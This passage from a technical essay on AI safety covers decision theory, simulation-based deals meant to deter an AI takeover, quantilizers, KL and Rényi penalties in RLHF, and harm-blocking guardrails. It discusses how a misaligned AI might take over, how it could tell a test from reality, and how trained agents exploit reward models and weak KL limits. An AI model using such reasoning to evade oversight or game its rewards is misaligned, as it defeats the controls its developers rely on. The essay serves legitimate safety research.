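Causal decision theory avoids the division. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links between the agent's action and the causes of that action, and sets the action directly. In the ray case, setting the action to B leaves the chance of a ray at 10^-9, so B is worth 100 − 10^-9 × 1,000 = 99.999999. This calculation doesn't use the agent's probability of choosing B, so it works even if the agent has rounded that probability to zero. Armstrong's agent is protected in the same way when its designers set the lost signal directly in its model.

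This approach also avoids some bad choices unrelated to rare actions. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly, writes to ask for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent pays, because payment is a sign that there is no scandal. Before any letter arrives, an agent with this policy expects to lose about $100 million, while an agent that refuses expects to lose only $600,000. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't prevent the scandal.

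Cutting the links requires a model in which the action is a single node with identifiable causes. A real agent's action arises from a great many transistors, and some choices take more computation than others and could overheat the transistors. It is unclear how such a model would represent this.

Causal decision theory also goes wrong when someone else runs the same program. Suppose an agent and its exact copy each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If the agent takes the copy's chance of cooperating as a fixed number p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both therefore defect and get 1, even though identical programs must make the same choice and both would get 2 by cooperating.

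A logical counterfactual would instead change the program's output wherever the program runs, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein favour this approach but say nobody has worked out a satisfactory version. To evaluate an action it won't take, the agent has to suppose that a deterministic program outputs something it does not output, which is a contradiction. It is also not obvious what else should change in this imaginary case, such as the output of another program that copies the agent 80% of the time or bases its choice on a rough model of the agent.

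### Demski's Dutch book

Demski argues that an agent can't safely let its counterfactual values differ from its conditional ones. The argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The example in *Dutch-Booking CDT* is an old puzzle in which Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or run, and is waiting in the predicted place. A causal agent can't influence where Death is, so while it is choosing it puts its chance of survival at 50%. It therefore pays 1 unit for a ticket that pays 3 if it lives. Once it has acted, it realises that Death is in the same place. A bookmaker now offers it half a unit for a promise to pay 3 if it lives, and it accepts. The ticket and the promise cancel out, and the agent has lost half a unit. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help the agent, because the offer comes whether or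 not it bought the ticket.

Diffractor objected that the trick fails for cosmic rays. Suppose going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −10, and a ray that makes the agent go right reduces the value by another 1,000. A bet big enough to tempt the agent to go right would make going right a normal choice instead of a sign of damage. Demski replied with an example that uses much smaller bets, where the ray has a probability of one in a million and exploration has a probability of one in a billion. Going right then has a counterfactual value of about −10 and a conditional value of about −1,009.

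In the general form of the argument, the bookmaker sells a ticket that counts only if the agent goes right. It pays the counterfactual value minus the actual result, or almost 1,000 after a ray. Before the agent chooses, the ticket is worth

P(right) × (counterfactual value − conditional value) ≈ 10^-6 × 1,000 = 0.001.

Suppose the agent buys the ticket for 0.0008, and at the moment of choice the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 0.0004. The ticket is void if the agent goes left, and when the agent considers going right, it expects the counterfactual value on average, so the agent values the ticket at nothing either way. It therefore sells, at a net loss of 0.0004.

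The loss can never exceed the first price, which is proportional to the probability of the action. If the action has a probability of 10^-20 and the gap is still 1,000, the loss is at most 10^-17. If the probability is 0, the agent won't pay anything for the ticket. So the argument needs probabilities bounded away from zero, meaning that they stay above some fixed positive number. Demski accepts this and says that disagreement between the two values becomes more tenable as the action becomes less likely. The argument is therefore weakest for very unlikely actions, which are the ones that caused the original problem.

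A defender of causal decision theory can use the same gap, because an agent that knows how it decides may know exactly what it will do, and every other action then has probability 0. Demski answers that realistic agents seldom know this with certainty. In the version with the ray, the agent could also foresee the resale and refuse the ticket, or distinguish between its choice and what its body then does. After it chooses left, a ray may still send it right, so the ticket is still worth 0.001 and selling it for 0.0004 would be foolish. This distinction answers the ray version well but doesn't help the agent in Damascus.

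*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a related case in which a causal agent loses money on average through a single choice, so there is no later deal to foresee. The paper then extends the case to a Dutch book over time. Another response is to change the conditional values. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses philosophers who hold that an agent, while deliberating, should not treat its acts as evidence about the past. On that view, choosing B is not evidence that a ray has already struck, and even an evidential agent would choose B.

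Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that the two values should agree but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. On Troll Bridge, the agent can then value crossing at 10 even while supposing that it has a proof that crossing leads to disaster. Since crossing looks best, the agent would cross, the troll would do nothing, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail. Demski also rejects forced exploration, because an agent that explores for long enough will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if there is one. The theory is unfinished. Demski expects the two values to converge only where the agent gets good feedback on its actions, and the agent gets almost none on an action that it takes once in 10^12 decisions.

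## Offers to an AI that might be in a simulation

The designs described so far all require access to the agent, because someone has to write its goals, its reward or its decision rule. Another proposal is meant for an AI whose builders got these wrong and which is about to take over the world. People who can't control such an AI might still be able to offer it a deal. The AI can't rule out that it is in a simulation run by someone who will reward it for sparing humanity. The more probable it thinks this is, the more tempting the deal.

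### Nelson's promise

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested deterring a rogue AI with a public promise. Suppose the AI wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. Nelson promised that if humanity built a friendly AI instead, he would ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off. If it relented, he would let it finish its calculation. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet and couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

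The philosopher Adam Elga had considered a human version, as Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In it, Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this.

Nelson also calculated how likely an AI would have to think it was the copy for the promise to change its behavior. In a simplified case, taking over the world is worth 1 to the AI, and taking it over while leaving people alone is worth 0.999. A copy gets 0.999 if it leaves people alone and nothing if it harms them. If the AI assigns probability p to being the copy, harming people has an expected value of 1 − p, while leaving them alone is worth 0.999 either way. The AI therefore does better to leave people alone if p is above 0.001.

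The AI in this example is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats each possible explanation of its observations as a computer program and halves the explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. The two explanations are nearly the same program, except that one has to pick out the first powerful AI ever built and the other the second. The AI leaves people alone as long as the program for the second AI is less than about ten bits longer, since 2^-10 is about 0.001.

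Nelson listed several ways the promise could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the question. Its programmers might have been sure that their own world was real and given the AI an axiom that it was not in a simulation. Such an axiom would set p to zero, so no promise could have any effect.

Nick Bostrom, who had argued in an earlier paper that people may be living in a simulation, called this kind of control "anthropic capture" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists it among methods for limiting what an AI can do, along with boxing (minimising the AI's contact with the outside world). Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to the AI itself, argues that the AI is probably being tested for benevolence in a simulation with an unknown number of levels. An AI that broke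 out of one level would therefore still have a reason to behave well.

### Ten planets for one

Dávid Matolcsi turned the idea into a detailed offer in 2024. If humanity builds a safe AI and spreads through the universe, some of its descendants will simulate many societies that are on the verge of building advanced AI. When a simulated AI takes over, they will watch what it does. They will give it ten planets in the real universe if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people unharmed and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that refuses can expect, at best, a server to run on. Matolcsi doesn't want to threaten anyone, so even that AI should end up glad that it exists.

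The AI has to rewrite its code early, before it can work out whether its world is real. As a real AI spreads through space, it will become surer that nobody is simulating it, because simulating so many galaxies would be pointless. By then, its rewritten code will prevent it from going back on the deal.

Suppose the AI values planets linearly, meaning that each extra planet is worth as much to it as the last. Let p be its probability that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it is not, so it accepts if

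10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11.

It therefore needs to think the chance is above about 9%. With a prize of R planets, the threshold is 1/(R + 1).

The value of p depends on how many civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose a fraction s of civilisations like ours succeed and each runs N simulations, while each failure produces one real AI. There are then sN simulated AIs for every 1 − s real ones. If s is one in a thousand and N is 1, p is about 0.1% and the AI refuses. If N is 1,000, p is about 50% and it accepts. Each successful civilisation then owes 10,000 planets in total, which it can easily give up if it owns galaxies. An AI that values planets linearly would be equally tempted by a single simulation with a prize of 10,000 planets.

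The AI may lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. If it can't use the whole Earth as a factory, it may start expanding later, and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses one five-billionth of the reachable universe, and allows for a loss of up to one hundred-millionth if aliens are also expanding. Ten planets would not make up for that loss, but an offer of one ten-millionth of the universe would restore the ratio of ten to one and the threshold of 1/11.

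### Seventy-five coin flips

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, doubts that s is anywhere near one in a thousand. In one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building safe AI need not think that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. They may be uncertain about something that is the same in every branch, such as how hard the problem is. Similarly, someone who has no idea whether the millionth digit of pi is odd gives it a 50% chance of being odd, although it is odd in every branch or in none.

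If the problem is too hard for us, nearly every branch fails, and the exceptions need a long run of luck. Soares considered what would happen if humanity were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. The fraction of successful branches would then be

2^-75 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-23, or about 3 × 10^-23.

With one simulation per success, this is also the AI's p. To save one Earth, the prize would have to exceed (1 − p)/p, or about 4 × 10^22 planets. Soares chose 75 because at that point the survivors could spend everything within reach and still struggle to buy a single star. If people do die in an AI takeover, he guesses that versions of them survive in an even smaller fraction of branches.

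Matolcsi replies that there is no reason to start counting from today. Any civilisation whose people were unsure how AI would turn out might make the same offer, including one that split off from ours 200 years ago. Soares answers that an earlier split brings in more survivors but also many more doomed civilisations for them to rescue. Still, he thinks 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could start 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. He guesses it would take more if they started now.

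A commenter used Soares's own life to argue that the figure of 10^-23 was too low. Suppose the risk of a takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on roughly one quantum accident, so one accident can change humanity's chances by about 10^-10, which is far more than 10^-23. This is a good argument against 10^-23 as an overall average, but it is weaker against Soares's claim, which is about worlds where the problem turned out to be too hard. His work may have made much less difference in those worlds.

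Civilisations could also insure one another. If one in a thousand succeeds and spends a millionth of its resources on rescues, and 99.9% of that is lost to distance and other inefficiencies, the AIs of the failed civilisations would receive about a trillionth of a universe each. Soares objects that similar civilisations will tend to fail together, and that others may make an AI better offers.

Soares withdrew one objection. He had argued that survivors would waste most of their money on AIs that never existed, since there are far more imaginable civilisations than real ones. While negotiating a bet with him, Matolcsi persuaded him that survivors could wait until real aliens nearby were about to launch a dangerous AI, then make their offer to that AI. Soares concluded that the simulation was then unnecessary, because the survivors could simply reveal themselves and buy the aliens' freedom.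 He expects most such buyers to act on a whim, but conceded that the share acting under a reciprocal bargain is not vanishingly small. If so, an AI has little reason to put its chance of being paid by anyone as low as 10^-23.

The survivors also might not keep their word. Wei Dai pointed out that nothing people promise today can bind their descendants, who may see better uses for the planets. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself because he feared that once he and his friends were safe, he would no longer want to hand over the planets.

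### Would an AI act on 10^-23?

People who agreed on p could still disagree about how an AI would act on it, for example if p were 2.6 × 10^-23 and the AI had to give up one planet to spare humanity.

| How the AI handles p | Offer of 10 planets | Offer of 10^23 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Refuses | Accepts, for an expected gain of 2.6 planets |
| Rounds it to zero | Refuses | Refuses |
| Applies a floor of 10^-9 | Refuses | Accepts, for an expected gain of 10^14 planets |
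| Treats "this world is real" as certain | Refuses | Refuses |
| Wavers between 10^-12 and 10^-30 | Refuses | Accepts at 10^-12, refuses at 10^-30 |

An AI that rounds the probability that an offer is genuine down to zero will refuse it, however large the promised reward, because the expected reward is zero. An AI that never lets this probability fall below a fixed minimum will accept a large enough promise from anyone. It will spare humanity for a promise of two billion planets, but it will also kill everyone if someone else promises three billion.

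Matolcsi would rather run many simulations with small prizes than one with an enormous prize, partly because the first AI to take over may not reason as theorists expect. If each success ran 10^22 simulations, p would rise to about 21%, and a prize of ten planets in each would be enough. This could help with an AI that ignores small probabilities, although the prizes would total 10^23 planets. But the AI gets 21% by multiplying a tiny s by a huge N, so if it has already rounded s to zero, it will still get zero.

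The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, responds to this kind of offer in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, which came out after GPT-5 was released in 2025. The response compares the offer to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An AI would have to weigh the tiny chance that somebody wants it to spare humanity against resources that would be very useful early in its expansion. It would also have to consider other remote possibilities, such as an alien who would be upset if it did *not* kill humanity.

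This objection is strong if p is around 10^-23, where almost any strange story is about as likely as its opposite, but weaker if p is 1% or more. MIRI sees no particular reason why simulators would favour an AI that treats people well, but Matolcsi's offer was meant to supply one. An AI that reads the offer learns that at least some people would want to reward such an AI, and Matolcsi considers humanity's descendants the most obvious candidates for simulating Earth at this moment in its history.

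Matolcsi accepts that an AI might dismiss the idea and keep the planet for itself. He guesses that an AI with this attitude couldn't carry out a complicated takeover, though he admits that some politically shrewd people would never take such an argument seriously.

### An AI that only wants to survive

Some AIs may have bounded goals, such as staying in existence or finishing one large task. Extra planets are of little use to them, but a simulator can offer them survival. Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing survival to a simulated AI that hands power to a successor that shares human values, giving it a 50% chance if it only spares humanity, and giving it at most a 25% chance if it does neither.

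Suppose sparing humanity in the real world would lower the AI's chance of survival by c. In a simulation, it raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points. The AI should spare humanity if

0.25p > c(1 − p).

If c is one in a million, p only has to be above about 4 × 10^-6, far below the 1/11 needed for an AI that wants planets. Handing over power is riskier. If it lowers the AI's chance of survival in the real world by 1% compared with sparing humanity, p has to be above about 2%.

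Simulators can't offer an AI that only wants to survive anything better than certain survival. If its probability p of being in a simulation is 2.6 × 10^-23, raising its chance of survival there from 0 to 1 would add only 2.6 × 10^-23 to its overall chance. Almost any real loss from accepting the offer would outweigh that gain. By contrast, simulators could keep offering more planets to an AI that wants planets. Bounded goals therefore let simulators offer much less at moderate probabilities, but they make the deal impossible at extremely small ones.

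### Telling a simulation from reality

MIRI's main argument is that an AI will know when it has reached the real world. Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. MIRI answers that reality is the first place large enough to explain where the AI came from, and that it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If the AI makes a brilliant stock trade, a billion trades by intelligent people may follow within a day, which the operators would find very hard to fake. MIRI also cites the evaluation group METR's finding that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested.

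This is a convincing case against simulations that an AI company could build today. But Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and could alter the AI's senses and even its thoughts. If necessary, they could use a real planet with fake stars. MIRI grants that an AI might still wonder about simulators like these, and in that case relies on its argument that the simulators have no reason to care about humanity.

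*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes removing evidence of the outside world even from the mathematics and logic inside the simulation, so that an AI could not prove that its world was real. This is meant to get around Soares's objections to such deals. Hiding the evidence would keep an AI from ruling out a simulation, but it would not make it more likely that anyone had survived to run one.

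## Safety limits computed from a learned model's rare events

Engineers can restrict an AI's choices, whereas rewards and promises leave it free to choose any action. They can limit how far it departs from what a trusted person would do, or block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Both restrictions depend on the probabilities a learned model assigns to things that hardly ever appear in its training data.

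### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer stays close to a base policy, a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of what a person might do.

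MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market along the way. A quantilizer chooses among the more profitable trades that a person might make, few of which would crash the market. The quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser for the job, as long as people rarely do so.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and divides what remains by q, so

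Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Let h(a) be the harm that a does, which is never below zero. Then

sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. The designer only needs to know that the base policy does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility among strategies that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. A strategy that takes an action with a base probability of 0 has no guaranteed limit on harm, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the base policy's average harm.

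The condition that h(a) is never negative also matters. If the utility function can omit huge benefits as well as huge harms, a benefit among the discarded actions could hide a harm among the retained ones. Carey proves that in this case plain imitation has the best guarantee.

Repeated decisions also weaken the limit. If a harmful plan takes ten steps and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each step ten times as likely, the whole plan becomes 10^10 times as likely.

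### A harmful action with an inflated probability

Suppose one action would be disastrous but scores higher than any other on the AI's utility function, and people take it with probability 10^-15. A quantilizer with q = 10^-6 that sampled from people's true behavior would take it with probability 10^-15/10^-6 = 10^-9. But the designers have only a learned model of what people do, which gives the action a probability of 10^-7. A quantilizer using this model takes the action with probability 10^-7/10^-6 = 0.1.

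| Model's probability for the disaster | Chance of disaster with q = 10^-6 | Chance of disaster with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^-15 (correct) | 10^-9 | 10^-13 |
| 10^-7 | 0.1 | 10^-5 |
| 10^-6 | 1 | 10^-4 |

The theorem still holds in every row, but it compares the quantilizer with the model, and the model is a hundred million times more likely than people to cause the disaster. A probability floor makes this worse if there are several disastrous actions. Ten of them at 10^-7 each would fill the top millionth, so the quantilizer would always choose one of them.

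Rounding to zero has the opposite effect. The quantilizer never takes an action that the model gives probability 0, so it avoids the disaster but also misses any brilliant idea that a person would have once in 10^15 attempts. An unstable estimate could put the action anywhere in the table.

A larger q reduces the damage but makes the system less capable. Designers could also avoid the model's errors by choosing only among recorded human actions, but they would need about a million recordings to get one from the top millionth. Carey's experiments had between 380 and 3,835 recorded runs for each of three simulated tasks, so the top 1% contained between 4 and 38 runs. Carey then trained networks to imitate the best runs, which reintroduced a learned model.

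In one of these tasks, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, although its real job was to stay up and travel far. A reinforcement learner trained on the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners in all three tasks, but only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. These results support the general idea of quantilization at moderate values of q, but they provide no evidence about actions that people take once in 10^15 attempts.

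### The KL penalty

Developers of chatbots have relied on a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. They then train the language model to earn high rewards. Because the reward model makes mistakes that training can exploit, the engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which serves as the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

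KL(P‖Q) = sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the base policy and P the new one. The unit is the nat. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, and the designers choose β.

If the new policy always takes an action whose base probability is p, every other term in the divergence is zero, so the divergence is −ln p. If the new policy takes that action only 1% of the time, the divergence is much smaller because the action's logarithm is multiplied by 0.01.

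| Base probability p | Cost of making the action certain | Cost of giving it a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 34.5 nats | 0.29 nats |
| 10^-7 | 16.1 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Rounding to zero therefore tightens the limit, and a floor loosens it. Suppose the designers set the limit at 20 nats. If the base policy correctly gives a disastrous action a probability of 10^-15, the limit prevents the agent from making that action certain. If a floor raises the probability to 10^-7, the agent can make it certain. When saturation causes the base policy to store the probability of its most likely answer as exactly 1, the limit becomes so tight that the agent can't give any other answer.

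A limit on KL divergence can be unsafe even if the learned model's probabilities are correct. If the model gives disaster a probability of 10^-15, a limit of 20 nats still allows a 60% chance of disaster. The quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become, whereas KL divergence averages over actions, so a small chance of something terrible adds little to it.

When designers use a penalty instead of a budget, the policy with the best score has a simple form. Its probability for an answer x is proportional to

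Q(x) × exp(reward of x / β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An output that has zero probability under the base policy therefore stays at zero. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the interpretation to training on tasks with checkable answers, where practical algorithms only approximate the formula.

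An error in the base policy's odds changes the best policy's odds by the same factor. According to a formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, the odds between two outputs under the best policy are their base odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose the disastrous answer's reward is 25β higher than every ordinary answer's. The multiplier is then e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. If the disastrous answer has a base probability of 10^-15, its probability under the best policy is about 0.007%, but a base probability of 10^-7 raises that to more than 99.9%.

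### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why a learned base policy is likely to err in the dangerous direction. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 0.5%. The person's divergence from the model is only about 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

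Training makes the person's divergence from the model small, but this only weakly constrains the probabilities the model gives to rare actions. If the model gives a probability of 10^-7 to something people never do, its predictions get worse by only about 10^-7 nats. But because of that error, an agent that is certain to take the action diverges from the model by 16.1 nats instead of infinitely.

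Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator. Like AIXI, it halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program length. One explanation of human behaviour is that people carry on as they always have. Another is that they do so until some event E happens, then do whatever maximises a utility function U. If E has never happened, the two explanations fit the data equally well. The second needs extra code only to describe E, U and a search for good actions. If this takes 20 bits, the second explanation gets about a millionth of the weight of the first, and an agent can switch to maximising U after E while diverging from the imitator by about 13.9 nats.

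More exactly, take any value v below the best that an agent could achieve when E happens. The theorem states that some policy achieves more than v with

KL(policy‖imitator) < c × [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)].

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, d is a fixed amount of code for the search, and c converts the units. The formula has no term for how the imitated people would really behave after E.

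More training data helps only because more of the simple events have then occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

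The theorem establishes that a policy needing only a small allowance exists, but it doesn't establish that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent could secure it by taking control of its own reward. The allowance needed also depends on the length of the extra code. If the code took 1,000 bits instead of 20, the switch would use about 693 nats. But the agent needs this amount only once, while an allowance per token (a word or piece of a word) grows for as long as the agent runs. At 0.1 nats per token, it could accumulate 693 nats in about 7,000 tokens.

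Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when an automatic scorer rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's base policy was Mixtral, and its total budget was 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. The agents used much of their 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none of the remaining nats. The agents with 10 nats managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, rated the untrained model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents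 and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

With a limit of ten nats, a trained agent can always do something that its base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent throughout even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that Mixtral overestimates how often this happens, though they didn't count real conversations. The experiment shows a trained agent adopting a simple behavior that is unlikely under its base model and being penalized only once for the change. It doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies are usually simple.

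Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that is still plausible. If three plausible models put the disastrous action at 10^-7, 10^-12 and 10^-15, a plain average is about 3 × 10^-8, but the pessimistic imitator uses 10^-15. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a human for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a budget relative to this imitator also stays within it relative to the person. If a model wrongly rounds a useful action's probability to zero, the only harm is the inconvenience of the agent having to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator.

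### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The penalty can fail even if every base probability is exact. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error. Whether the penalty works depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are provably policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. For example, suppose the base policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t², for large t. A new policy that raises this probability to 100/t adds at least 100 to the average reward, and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches zero as t grows.

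| Reward level t | Base probability | New probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^-6 | 0.1 | 1.1 nats |
| 10^6 | 10^-12 | 10^-4 | 0.0017 nats |
| 10^9 | 10^-18 | 10^-7 | 0.0000024 nats |

The agent gives up less for the same gain when the answer is rarer. If these rewards are all error, the true utility is no higher than before. A floor of 10^-9 would further reduce what the agent gives up in the last row, but that amount is already close to zero. Rounding 10^-18 to zero would prevent the agent from getting the gain in that row, but not in the others.

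If the reward is light-tailed, a large gain in average reward requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is e^-t, the same gain of 100 requires about 100 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. They doubt that the independence assumption holds in practice.

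They also tested two reward models from that time. Rewards for ordinary text looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. A search for the text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highest found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama 2, the language model that served as the base policy, gave this text a log-probability of about −1,340, or a probability of roughly 10^-582. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

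A probability like 10^-582 can be estimated as a product of 133 token probabilities that average about one in 24,000. If the model doubled each of them, the product would be too large by a factor of 10^40, but the penalty for making the text certain would fall by only 92 nats out of 1,340. Errors like these have a fairly small effect on the KL penalty because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. The effect is proportionally much larger when a simple action that should have a probability of 10^-15 gets 10^-7.

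### Replacing or dropping the penalty

Since 2024, researchers have mostly tried other penalties, made the reward itself more cautious, or done without the KL term. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, take up the problem that Kwa and colleagues identified. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in an action's probability more severely. At order 2 it is

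ln(sum of P(x)²/Q(x)).

Every row in the table above then has a divergence of about 9.2 nats, so the divergence no longer shrinks as answers get rarer. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), which a quantilizer caps at 1/q. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed cap on Rényi divergence limits how far the reward can rise for a wide class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t².

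They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, rose at first and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) had reported similar gains from a related penalty, the chi-squared divergence, applied to the situations an agent ends up in instead of to its individual actions.

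Rényi penalties depend more heavily on the base probabilities than KL does. With the correct base probability of 10^-15, a 1% chance of disaster incurs a penalty of 25.3 nats under the order-2 Rényi penalty, compared with 0.29 under KL. If the base policy instead gives the disaster a probability of 10^-7, the Rényi penalty falls to 6.9 nats. A Rényi limit of 20 nats would therefore block the 1% chance when the base probability is correct, but allow it when the base probability is 10^-7. The Rényi penalty is the better safeguard when the base probabilities are accurate, but a floor on those probabilities is a greater concern than it is under KL.

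Pessimistic rewards reduce the reliance on base probabilities. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model designed to give low scores to answers whose quality was uncertain produced better results without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to a system that generates many answers and picks the one with the highest reward. The method lowers the scores of answers that look unusual for the language model. It therefore needs a reliable detector of unusual answers, and that detector misses harmful answers that look ordinary.

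Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because such models have to move far from their starting point anyway, and a fixed rule that checks the final answer replaces the learned reward model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several other projects that got good results without the penalty. It also lists two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and did well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as usual for reasoning models.

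Where the KL penalty remains, it may be too weak to prevent a rare disaster. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With β that small, making an action with a base probability of 10^-15 certain incurs a penalty of 34.5 × 0.0001, or about 0.003 units of reward, so a slightly higher reward for that action can outweigh it.

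### Blocking actions above a threshold

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action just before the AI takes it. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. Because the system's theory of the world may be wrong, the guardrail considers every theory that is still plausible given the data and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If two plausible theories predict risks of 10^-12 and 10^-6, the estimate is at least 10^-6.

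They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true risk for any action. A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. The proof requires the true theory's initial probability to be above zero and α to be smaller than δ times that probability.

That requirement can involve tiny probabilities even when the threshold doesn't. If the system weights theories as AIXI does, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a probability of about 10^-30. With δ at 0.1%, α must be below about 10^-33. A program that rounds such small numbers to zero may assign the true theory a probability of zero at the start, and no later evidence could raise it.

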